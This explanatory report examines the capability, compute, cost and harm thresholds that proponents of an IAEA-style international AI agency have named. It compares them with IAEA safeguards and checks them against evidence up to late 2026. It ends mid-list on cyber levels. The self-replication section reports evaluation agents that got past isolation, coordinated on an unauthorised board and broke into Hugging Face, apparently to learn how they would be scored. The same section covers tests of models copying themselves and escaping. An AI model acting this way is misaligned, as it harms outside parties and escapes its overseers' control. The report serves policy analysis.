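# Capability Thresholds Named by Proponents of an IAEA-Style Agency for AI

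## How the IAEA works and what an AI version would have to define

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear activity to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Since 2023, several prominent people have proposed something like it for artificial intelligence, including OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, UN Secretary-General António Guterres, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Some want a fairly close copy of the agency, and others want only parts of it. Most have also indicated a condition, or *trigger*, that would make such oversight necessary, such as AI systems reaching a certain level of ability or becoming able to do a certain amount of damage. Only some triggers are precise enough to check against events, and the IAEA's practice gives a fair idea of what a checkable one looks like.

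### What the agency does

The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, gives it two jobs, which are to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy and to ensure, so far as it can, that the help it gives does not serve any military purpose. The second job has grown into a worldwide system of checks known as safeguards, which is mainly what people have in mind when they propose the agency as a model for AI.

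Safeguards start with a declaration. A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must send the IAEA a report of all its nuclear material and a list of all its nuclear facilities, including empty ones and ones still under construction, with design information for each. *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, 2013) explains that the agency must then establish that the declaration is both correct and complete, which includes checking that the state has not left out any facilities.

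The IAEA's basic method of checking is a kind of bookkeeping. Inspectors count items such as fuel assemblies, take their own measurements, and compare the results with the state's declared figures and the operator's records, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Seals and surveillance equipment help cover the time between visits. Inspectors also take environmental samples, monitor some movements of material remotely, and make some visits unannounced, according to the IAEA's overview of safeguards. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the UN Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, and had reached conclusions for 179 states (News, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access*, 2026).

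Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out what happens when inspectors find a breach. They report it to the director general, who passes the report to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Each step is mandatory, so in theory the process is automatic, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out.

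Non-compliance cases are rare and can move slowly. The VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, counted six up to that year. The Board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025 but did not vote to report it to the Security Council until September 2026, nearly fifteen months later. The vote was 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and because both hold vetoes on the Council, Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, thought concrete action unlikely. On 19 November inspectors still had no access to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. The agency itself can withdraw its assistance, ask for its materials back and suspend a member's privileges, but stronger measures are up to the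 Security Council.

### A threshold in kilograms

Inspectors cannot track every gram, so the agency needs a figure for how much missing material matters, which it calls the *significant quantity*. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as roughly the amount of material from which the making of a nuclear explosive could not be ruled out, allowing for manufacturing losses. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium below that level.

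Under the agency's standard criteria, inspectors at a facility must do enough work to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing over the accounting period. How often they inspect depends partly on estimates of how long it would take to turn the material into weapon components: seven to ten days for plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal, but three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium.

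Before the attacks of June 2025, for example, the agency estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities of 25 kg each. This matches the "10 nuclear weapons" in press reports, which, as Murphy notes, assume that Iran would enrich the material further.

Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the figure as the minimum needed for a bomb, and points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's number. If the agency adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often and its member states would have to pay for the extra inspections, so the change would be political as well as technical. People disagree about where the threshold should be, but once it is set, they can tell whether a store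 of plutonium exceeds it by measuring the store.

Rules separate from the significant quantity determine what the agency oversees. For example, ore in a mine is exempt from the ordinary safeguards procedures, which apply in full only once uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. A state with very little material and no nuclear facility can sign a protocol that suspends most of the procedures. An AI agency would need both kinds of rule, one for which systems it covers and another for how large a breach its inspectors must be able to detect.

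### The agency came before its mandate

US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in his "Atoms for Peace" address to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, at a time of what the agency's *History* calls "deep fears and expectations" about nuclear technology. Its Statute came into force on 29 July 1957. The Statute's only numerical condition was that eighteen states ratify it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its entry into force did not depend on any stock of plutonium or number of warheads.

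On that day the agency had no general right to inspect anybody. The safeguards provisions of the Statute are, in Rockwood's phrase, "not self-executing". A state does not accept inspections by becoming a member; it has to consent to them, usually in a separate agreement. The powers came in pieces:

- In 1959 the Board approved the first ad hoc safeguards arrangements, and in January 1961 the first general set of procedures, which applied only to small reactors.
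- Between 1964 and 1968 it extended the procedures to larger reactors, to plants that reprocess spent fuel and to plants that make new fuel.
- On 5 March 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force. It obliges every member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The Board approved the standard terms for these agreements in 1972.
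- In 1992, after Iraq's secret weapons programme had come to light, the Board affirmed that inspectors must also verify the absence of undeclared material. In 1997 it approved a further protocol that gives them wider access in states that sign it.

The system still has a large gap by design. The treaty does not require its five recognised nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) to accept safeguards, and they choose what to place under inspection. The numerical threshold came fairly late. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, whom Moore quotes, traces the 25 kg figure to the agency's first safeguards glossary, published in 1980.

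The IAEA was founded nearly thirteen years before the treaty that gave it most of its inspection work. For AI, two easily confused kinds of trigger therefore need to be kept separate. A *founding condition* sets when the agency should be created. A *coverage threshold* sets which AI systems or projects it would oversee. OpenAI's founders were describing a coverage threshold when they suggested in May 2023 that companies should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold", as Quartz reported.

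The difference affects what follows once AI reaches a threshold. If AI meets a founding condition before governments have set up an agency, then by the proponent's own reasoning the agency is late. If a model passes a coverage threshold, it follows only that an agency, if one existed, would cover that model. The proponent may well think the agency should exist by then, but that is a further claim, and not everyone who names a threshold makes it.

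### What would take the place of the kilogram

A few terms recur in the AI proposals. *Compute* is the computing power used to train or run a model. It is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's *training compute* is the total number of these operations used to train it. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures speed.) A *frontier model* is one whose general capability is at or near the highest reached so far.

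The other two terms are looser. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ widely, so a trigger that mentions AGI is only as clear as the definition given with it. *Superintelligence*, as OpenAI used the word in 2023, means future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI.

The triggers that proponents have named fall into four kinds, and each would need a different measurement.

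Measuring compute requires counting the FLOP in a training run or establishing the size of the computer. The developer or the data centre's owner would report the number, and inspectors would check it against the chips and the electricity used.

If the threshold were set in money, auditors with access to the company's accounts would have to work out what a particular model or computer cost and agree on which expenses to include.

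*Capability.* Evaluators independent of the developer would have to run an agreed test, with an agreed pass mark, on the model itself.

To apply a threshold based on harm, investigators would have to measure the damage and trace it to an AI system. If the proponent means future harm, forecasters would have to estimate it.

A *compute threshold* is a coverage threshold based on training compute, or on the size or cost of the computer. A threshold based on a computer's price counts as a compute threshold as well as a monetary one, because the price is a proxy for size. A *capability threshold* is based on what a model can do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

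For capability thresholds, the main difficulty with the nuclear comparison is that inspectors can weigh fissile material but not capability. Two competent laboratories measuring the same sample of plutonium should get nearly the same answer, but two competent teams testing the same model may not, because the result depends on which tasks they choose, what tools they let the model use and how hard they work to get its best performance. A pass shows that the model can do the task under those conditions. A failure is weaker evidence, since another team with better tools might succeed with the same model a month later. States would therefore have to agree on how to measure capability as well as on the threshold itself, whereas for plutonium they have to agree only on the threshold.

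Compute and money are closer to the kilogram, because both can be added up. But proponents are worried about what a model can do, and these measures are useful to the extent that they track that capability. Even an exact measurement of compute or money can track it badly.

### How to tell whether a trigger has been met

A trigger counts as *crossed* if public evidence up to late 2026 shows that events met the condition as its author worded it. It counts as *not crossed* if the condition is definite enough to check but the evidence does not show that events met it. It is *untestable* if the author gave no figure, test or event that would let two well-informed people settle a disagreement about whether it was crossed. An untestable warning can still be sound, but nobody can say on what date it came true.

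A company's claim about its own model is weaker evidence than an outside measurement. A proponent's own words are more reliable than a journalist's summary, because small changes in wording can change the threshold. For example, Quartz introduced OpenAI's 2023 proposal with a scenario in which models become "more intelligent than people", which is a lower threshold than a system dramatically more capable than AGI.

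Proponents also change which triggers they name. A trigger is *restated* if the proponent later repeats it in substance, even in different words, *replaced* if they substitute a different condition, and *dropped* if they return to the same question and no longer mention it. Leaving it out of an interview about something else does not count as dropping it.

Suppose a minister says in 2024 that the world should create an AI agency once an AI system can run a national power grid without human operators, and that the agency should then inspect every training run that costs more than $1 billion. The first part is a founding condition based on capability, and the second is a coverage threshold based on spending. By 2026, an AI system has run one region's grid overnight, and a company has spent $2 billion on a training run. The founding condition has not been met, because the system ran only a regional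 grid. The training run has crossed the coverage threshold, but there is no agency to inspect it. If the minister had said only "once AI can handle critical infrastructure", her founding condition would have been untestable, because it doesn't specify which infrastructure or how much human help is allowed. If she announces in 2026 that the time for an agency will come after the first blackout caused by AI, she has replaced a capability trigger with a harm trigger.

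## OpenAI's May 2023 proposal and the capabilities it named

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee, where he named specific dangerous capabilities while answering questions about a US licensing agency. Six days later he and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short post calling for an international agency, "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts", but the post did not list any such capabilities.

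### Licensing in the United States

OpenAI had already asked for some government oversight in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, published in February 2023. It wrote that major governments should have "insight about training runs above a certain scale", but gave no figure for this compute threshold. "Insight" suggests that governments would receive information about training runs, with no power to approve or stop them. OpenAI also wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models.

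By May Altman preferred thresholds based on capabilities. His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), asked the US government to consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". Senator Jon Ossoff said that any such law would have to define what it regulated, and asked Altman for a definition. According to the rush transcript (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*), Altman replied that the easiest method would be a compute threshold, which lawmakers would have to raise or lower as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He thought capability thresholds would be harder to apply but more accurate, and he left the choice of capabilities to Congress.

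Ossoff pressed Altman to name some capabilities. Altman first offered to follow up with the senator's office, and then, "in the spirit of just opining", gave two examples: a model that can persuade or manipulate people, or influence their behaviour or beliefs, and a model that could "help create novel biological agents". The Washington Times (2023) reported the same two examples and described him as reluctant to give them.

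Altman gave a third example when Senator John Kennedy asked for two or three concrete reforms. He proposed an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", a set of safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities, and independent audits. One of the tests would be whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape from the developer's computers. PBS's *Watch live* gives this wording, which the rush transcript garbles. The replication test would help determine whether the developer could release a model, whereas the other two examples, persuasion and biology, would determine which models needed a licence.

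Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time, rather than for what models could do in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with his persuasion example. Earlier in the hearing, he had told Senator Josh Hawley that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the next year. If persuasion was a good threshold for licensing and existing models could already do it, those models should have needed licences.

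Altman had agreed to Kennedy's request for the list of tests, but his answers of 22 June, a month after the post, contain less than he had promised. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) responded to a request for a list of dangerous-capability evaluations by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, which described OpenAI's safety testing of that model. When asked which tests a model had to pass before release, he wrote that OpenAI sometimes set numerical targets, such as refusing a certain percentage of harmful requests, and sometimes relied on broader judgement, such as whether its understanding of the risks had "converged".

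In the same answers he supported licensing for future models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". This threshold is relative and would rise each time a developer showed that a stronger model was safe. He also listed "precisely how to define such models" among the open questions. Ossoff had asked him this five weeks earlier.

### Something global

Altman's remarks about an international body came mostly in reply to other senators, and none included a threshold. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and AI critic testifying beside him, had suggested an international agency for AI. Senator Dick Durbin wondered how one could work, since a US agency would have no authority over AI developed elsewhere. Altman supported Marcus, saying that the United States should lead, "but to be effective we do need something global", and adding, "We've done it before with the IAEA."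 He thought it was feasible because few companies could supply the necessary chips and the United States had power over them.

Altman was flexible about the form of oversight. When Senator Lindsey Graham raised China, Altman answered that oversight did not have to come from a world organisation, as long as some set of controls had global effect. Senator Peter Welch said he would be more confident in an American agency than in international discussions, and Altman thought there was a way to do both. He was even vaguer in his written statement, where he asked policymakers to examine "potential intergovernmental oversight mechanisms".

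At the hearing, Graham also compared AI licensing to the work of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants in the United States, and Welch made a similar point about reactors. Altman called it a great analogy. This comparison is easy to confuse with the one to the IAEA, but the commission regulates companies, whereas the IAEA inspects states.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that anyone could think of five regulatory failures for every success, and that this applied to the IAEA too. He warned that AI companies would easily outmaneuver a new agency that lacked enough scientific expertise.

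### The post of 22 May

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever connected a threshold to an international agency for the first time. They thought the world was "likely to eventually need" such an agency for superintelligence, which would oversee any effort above "a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold". They did not give a compute figure or a test for the capability.

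The parenthesis leaves open whether the threshold should measure capability or compute. As Altman had told Ossoff, more efficient algorithms change how much compute a given capability requires. A compute threshold set in 2023 could therefore miss a later model that was just as capable but needed less compute to train. A capability threshold would need agreed tests, which Altman could not yet provide. OpenAI seems to have leaned towards compute for practical reasons, writing that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and give some hope that the plan would be workable.

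The agency OpenAI proposed would have more power than the IAEA in at least one respect. Its powers to inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards would be roughly those of a nuclear inspectorate. But it could also restrict how widely a developer deployed a system and set the level of security around it, whereas the IAEA depends on the Security Council for strong measures. OpenAI did not explain how states would come to give an AI agency such authority.

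OpenAI suggested reaching an international agency in steps. Companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what the agency might one day require, then individual countries would implement those requirements, and eventually the international authority would take over. The IAEA also gained its powers in stages. However, OpenAI named no event or level of capability that should prompt the move from one step to the next.

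The agency was one of three ideas in the post. Another was technical research on making superintelligence safe. The third was coordination among the leading developers, either through a joint project set up by major governments or through an agreement, enforced by the new agency, to limit how much frontier capability could grow each year. A limit on growth would need an even finer measure than a threshold, because inspectors would have to determine how much more capable models were than those of the year before.

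The proposal was clearer about which systems to exempt. OpenAI wanted companies and open-source projects to be free to build models below the threshold without licences or audits. It judged that the systems of 2023 were far below that threshold and had risks similar to those of other internet technologies. The systems that worried OpenAI would have "power beyond any technology yet created".

They also thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. This is a forecast, running until May 2033, rather than a threshold, but it is the post's most concrete description of the kind of AI they had in mind. Within a month, António Guterres said he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, and Altman later suggested a threshold in dollars.

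### The lobbying charge

Critics noticed that exempting every existing system suited OpenAI. On 20 June 2023, Perrigo (2023) reported in TIME, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, that the company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act while publicly calling for stronger rules. He cited documents from 2022. He wrote, in a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI Lobbied the EU To Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), that OpenAI had repeatedly argued that officials should not class its general-purpose systems, including GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2, as "high risk". That label would have brought legal duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

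OpenAI told TIME that EU policymakers had asked for its comments on the draft, that it had drawn on its experience deploying systems like GPT-3, and that the draft had since changed substantially. The lobbying came before Altman's call for licences, which helps OpenAI's case a little, but the company's position had hardly changed. In 2022 it wanted European officials to regulate its current products lightly, and in May 2023 its leaders wanted the same for current products everywhere, with strict oversight to come later.

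The exemption can be defended. Altman told the senators that the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that rules only large companies could afford would hurt start-ups and open-source projects. Marcus agreed and warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use regulation to keep out small ones. The argument against the exemption is that weaker systems also do harm. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness, wanted companies held responsible for the harm AI was already causing, such as election misinformation. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* similarly argued that a badly drawn capability threshold could leave narrow or "weak" systems, which attract less public attention, without oversight.

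The charge gained weight on 8 May 2025, when Altman returned to the Senate and said it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before release (Tech Brew, 2025). Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called the hearing a notable shift in posture for some industry leaders, including Altman. Models had become considerably more capable between the two hearings, so by the reasoning of 2023 the case for licensing should have grown stronger. However, this reversal concerned national approval and does not show that he had given up on an international body.

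### Persuasion

Persuasion is the capability on Altman's list that AI has most clearly reached. He did not specify how persuasive a model had to be, or compared with whom. If his wording is taken literally, models may have passed the threshold before he proposed it. Marcus had brought the senators a paper, not yet peer reviewed, called "Interacting with opinionated language models changes user views". A threshold that low would require a licence for nearly every chatbot, which Altman plainly did not intend.

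On a stricter reading, AI would have to persuade better than people who are good at it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result matters more here because donating is a change in behaviour, and Altman had mentioned behaviour as well as beliefs.

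On any reasonable reading of Altman's words, AI had crossed this threshold by June 2026. The paper is a preprint, and an experiment with willing participants doesn't show that AI can swing an election or talk people out of their deepest convictions, but Altman's threshold didn't require either.

### Novel biological agents

The word "novel" in Altman's biology example is important because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, has separate levels for known and novel threats. A model is "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Altman's example is closer to the "Critical" level, which a model reaches if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

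In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology as a precaution. In *ChatGPT agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The classification therefore shows that OpenAI could no longer comfortably rule out the lower threshold, but it falls well short of showing that a model had passed the higher one.

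Anthropic makes a similar distinction between known chemical and biological weapons, which its CB-1 threshold covers, and novel ones, which CB-2 covers. In May 2025 it turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it judged that its models had not crossed CB-2, but wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is fairly close to Altman's "help create", and a reader who put little weight on "novel" could reasonably conclude that Mythos 5 had passed his threshold.

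Both companies were judging their own models, mostly from tests on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in a laboratory. They had 153 novices attempt a series of tasks modelled on work in virology, randomly assigning them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core sequence, so the main measure showed no sign of a benefit from AI. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

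The trial is good evidence against a large effect for novices using mid-2025 models, but so few people finished in either group that it could easily have missed a modest one. It also did not test the stronger models of 2026 or experts, who are the most likely to create something new. On the public evidence, AI had not crossed Altman's biology threshold by late 2026. I am less confident in that verdict than in the one on persuasion, because it depends so much on companies' assessments of their own products.

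### Self-replication and escape

AI models were far from having this capability in 2023. OpenAI arranged for the Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, to test whether GPT-4 could act autonomously. The group's preliminary finding was that the model was ineffective at replicating itself and acquiring resources.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured a sharp improvement in the skills needed for self-replication. It tests models in controlled environments on smaller parts of the process, such as obtaining computing power or copying a model's files. *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put the best models' success rate on these tasks at about 5% in 2023 and about 60% in 2025. A model with a high average could still fail one step nearly every time, and it would have to complete them all to survive outside a laboratory.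 *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the institute, found that models could do many of the parts but struggled to set themselves up somewhere they could keep running.

The most serious real incident happened in July 2026. Over three days, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out.

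METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the evaluation would score them. OpenAI afterwards paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

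The agents got past the limits their developer set and broke into a company that had nothing to do with the test. That covers much of what people fear when they talk about AI escaping. To self-replicate, a model would also have to copy itself onto computers its developer doesn't control and keep running there. Breaking into another company might be a first step toward that. Altman's test combined self-replication with escape. The incident came closer to meeting it than anything before, but public evidence does not show that any model has fully met it.

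### Expert skill in most domains

The post's description of AI that exceeds experts in most domains is harder to test, because it requires deciding what counts as a domain and how many make "most". The nearest thing to a direct measurement is *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025), a test that OpenAI introduced in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which.

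At the launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported rates of 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 (*Introducing GPT-5.2*) and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 (*Introducing GPT-5.4*).

These numbers include ties, so they measure how often a model did at least as well as an expert, not how often it did better. The tasks are also self-contained. The model gets clear instructions and the relevant files and produces one piece of work, while real jobs involve working out what the task is, asking colleagues, and dealing with the consequences of earlier mistakes. All the tasks can be done on a computer, which excludes work such as surgery and plumbing. Within those limits, AI had reached or was close to expert level in a wide range of office work by early 2026.

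The other half of the description, productive work on the scale of one of the largest corporations, is untestable as written because such work has no accepted unit. Measuring it by the revenue from AI products, the hours of work they replace or the value customers get from them would give very different results.

### Has the condition for an agency been met?

Someone who thinks AI has reached the threshold can point to most of the evidence above. AI can out-persuade experts, developers take precautions against biological misuse that they did not think necessary in 2023, hundreds of agents have broken into an outside company, and models do much office work about as well as professionals. If these are the capabilities that worried Altman, most have arrived or are close, and the agency should already exist.

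This argument combines the thresholds from one proposal with the agency from another. Altman suggested persuasion and the creation of novel biological agents as thresholds for deciding which AI models would need a US licence. If AI had indisputably crossed both, it would follow that he should have wanted US licensing, which he opposed by 2025, but nothing would follow directly about an international agency.

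OpenAI proposed that the agency oversee superintelligence *efforts*, meaning the projects trying to build it, and warned that "we can't just be reactive" where there was a risk to human existence. An agency that started work only after a project had succeeded would not serve that purpose. The opposite view, that OpenAI reserved the agency for superintelligence itself, therefore misreads the post, though its supporters are right that no such system exists. OpenAI's definition requires a system dramatically more capable than AGI, and a model that professionals still beat on about one office task in six does not meet it.

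Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence, and Meta created a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs the following year. The post would subject such projects to inspection only if they exceeded "a certain" level of capability or compute. Its condition for founding the agency was that the world would "eventually" need one. Neither condition can be tested as written, and a government that wanted to follow the proposal in 2026 would have had to choose the inspection threshold itself.

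## Altman's cost and global-harm triggers, 2024 to 2025

In an interview on the All-In podcast on 10 May 2024, a year after OpenAI's post on superintelligence, Altman named two more conditions for international oversight. One was the harm an AI system could cause, and the other was the price of the computer that trained it.

### The podcast interview

When a host asked Altman about AI regulation and California's proposed rules, he said that most of the Californian proposals he had seen concerned him, and that he feared each state making its own rules. But he expected frontier systems to become "capable of causing significant global harm", and for those systems he wanted "some sort of international agency" to make sure developers did reasonable safety testing. He compared this with the global oversight of nuclear weapons and synthetic biology, where the damage can spread well beyond one country.

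Altman put this moment in the "not super distant future" and said he was not talking about "decades and decades", but he didn't commit to a particular decade. He also said he might be wrong.

When a host raised the danger of regulatory capture, Altman replied that he would be fine with an agency that looked only at models trained on computers costing "more than 10 billion or more than 100 billion or whatever dollars". He accepted this limit to reassure his hosts, and "or whatever" suggests he was not attached to either number. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says an international agency should monitor the 'most powerful'* (2024) reported the proposed agency and the harm condition but left out the cost threshold.

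Later in the interview, Altman gave two examples of models that could cause the harm he had in mind. One was a model capable of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of ever more capable successors. The other was a model that could autonomously design and deploy a bioweapon. He wanted international testing for any model with a "reasonable chance" of posing such a threat, even if nobody intended to use it that way. He was not worried about models at the level of GPT-4 causing a catastrophe.

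Altman preferred an agency to a detailed law because he thought any law would be out of date within twelve months, even if experts drafted it. The agency would test how the product behaves, roughly as aircraft certification does. He thought it would be crazy for officials to audit a company's source code and inspect each of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

The harm condition is both a founding condition and a coverage threshold, whereas the cost line is only a coverage threshold.

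### What a dollar line would do

A cost threshold exempts start-ups because they cannot afford a $10 billion computer. One of the hosts compared such machines to the raw material for a nuclear bomb, which very few people have. Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, estimates their size from satellite images, building permits and company statements.

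A cost threshold is harder to apply when developers rent computing power. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis, belongs to SpaceXAI, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* also lists Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, as users. Read literally, Altman's words would require inspection of a small model trained on a rented part of Colossus 2, because the whole computer cost more than $10 billion. To spare start-ups in practice, a rule would have to count only the part of the computer that each developer used.

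As chips improve, developers can also build more computing power without crossing a fixed dollar line. Epoch AI measures a site's computing capacity by the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would match it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts SpaceXAI's older Memphis site at 276,000 H100 equivalents for $12.9 billion, or about 214,000 per $10 billion. Colossus 2, the newer site, has 1,112,000 for $35.8 billion, or about 311,000 per $10 billion. A developer staying just under the $10 billion line could therefore have about 45% more computing power with the newer site's mix of chips than with the older site's.

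Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports that the record for power has doubled every ten. Chips still cost about the same per watt, so a site's price roughly follows its power. These rates imply that a dollar buys twice as much computing about every two years, and more efficient algorithms add to the effect. A fixed $10 billion threshold would therefore exempt stronger models each year unless someone kept lowering it.

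### The price of Colossus 2

In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest AI data centre in operation, with about 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity of its computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates the capital cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $38 million per megawatt. The calculation is:

946 MW × $38 million per MW ≈ $35.9 billion

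Epoch's figure for the site is $35.8 billion, about three and a half times Altman's lower figure and a little over a third of his higher one.

The result does not depend much on the details. If the building is not counted as part of the computer, servers and networking alone, which account for $26 million of the $38 million per megawatt, bring Colossus 2 to about $24.6 billion. Epoch says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which gives a range of roughly $26 billion to $50 billion for the whole site. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* used an apparently higher rate of $44 billion per gigawatt, but it counted only the servers' power, and the two rates nearly agree after adjusting for that.

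The table compares Altman's two thresholds with the large sites of late 2026. The costs of New Carlisle and Stargate Abilene come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. The costs of Prometheus and two Fairwater sites are Epoch's power estimates multiplied by the $38 million rate.

| Site or line | IT power (MW) | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Altman's lower line* | *263* | *$10 billion* |
| Colossus 1 | 340 | $12.9 billion |
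| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | $24.2 billion |
| Meta Prometheus | 676 | $25.7 billion |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | $31.2 billion |
| Colossus 2 (September) | 946 | $35.8 billion |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | $39.3 billion |
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin (planned, 2028) | 2,263 | $86.0 billion |
| *Altman's higher line* | *2,632* | *$100 billion* |

The cost of Colossus 2 passed $10 billion early in 2026. Epoch AI estimated it at $9.1 billion in January and $18.6 billion in April. New Carlisle had overtaken Colossus 2 by 6 November, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A later Epoch AI page puts Colossus 2 ahead again at 1,246 MW, or about $47 billion at the same cost per megawatt.

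No operating site costs close to $100 billion. If the power capacity of the largest site kept doubling every ten months, a site would reach that price in late 2027, but even the largest project that Epoch tracks, Fairwater Wisconsin, falls short. These estimates depend on the assumed cost per gigawatt. OpenAI (2025) told the White House science office that its Stargate project had nearly seven gigawatts of planned capacity for over $400 billion, or about $57 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost well over $100 billion, though the two rates may not cover the same costs.

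Altman's lower threshold had therefore been crossed by 2026, but his higher one had not. He was referring to models trained on such computers, so the lower threshold was crossed only if someone had trained a model on one. That is very likely, since six of these sites were running and several leading developers were using them. An agency would have had at least six sites to look at under the lower threshold and none under the higher one.

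### The cost of one training run

Altman defined his threshold by the price of the computer, which is easy to confuse with the cost of training one model. A company pays for the computer once, then uses it for years to carry out many training runs and serve customers.

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 million per megawatt per year to own and run, including a share of the purchase price. At that rate, Colossus 2 costs about $8 billion a year. A training run that used the entire site for three months would cost about $2 billion. A $10 billion run would take about fifteen months, and a $100 billion run would take more than twelve years.

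This estimate is rough because Epoch modelled a grid-powered site, while Colossus 2 uses gas turbines. It also leaves out researchers' salaries. A plausible training run still costs several times less than $10 billion. Altman's line, if shortened to "models that cost more than $10 billion", would describe a threshold that AI companies do not appear to have crossed.

### Critical cyber capability and global harm

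Altman gave no number for "significant global harm", but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a scale for dangerous capabilities. In an interview for Axios' *OpenAI's warning*, he named cybersecurity and biology as the main areas the framework tracks and said he expected significant cyber threats within a year.

The version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025 describes two levels of cyber capability:

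- A model is **High** if it removes existing obstacles to carrying out cyberattacks on a large scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.
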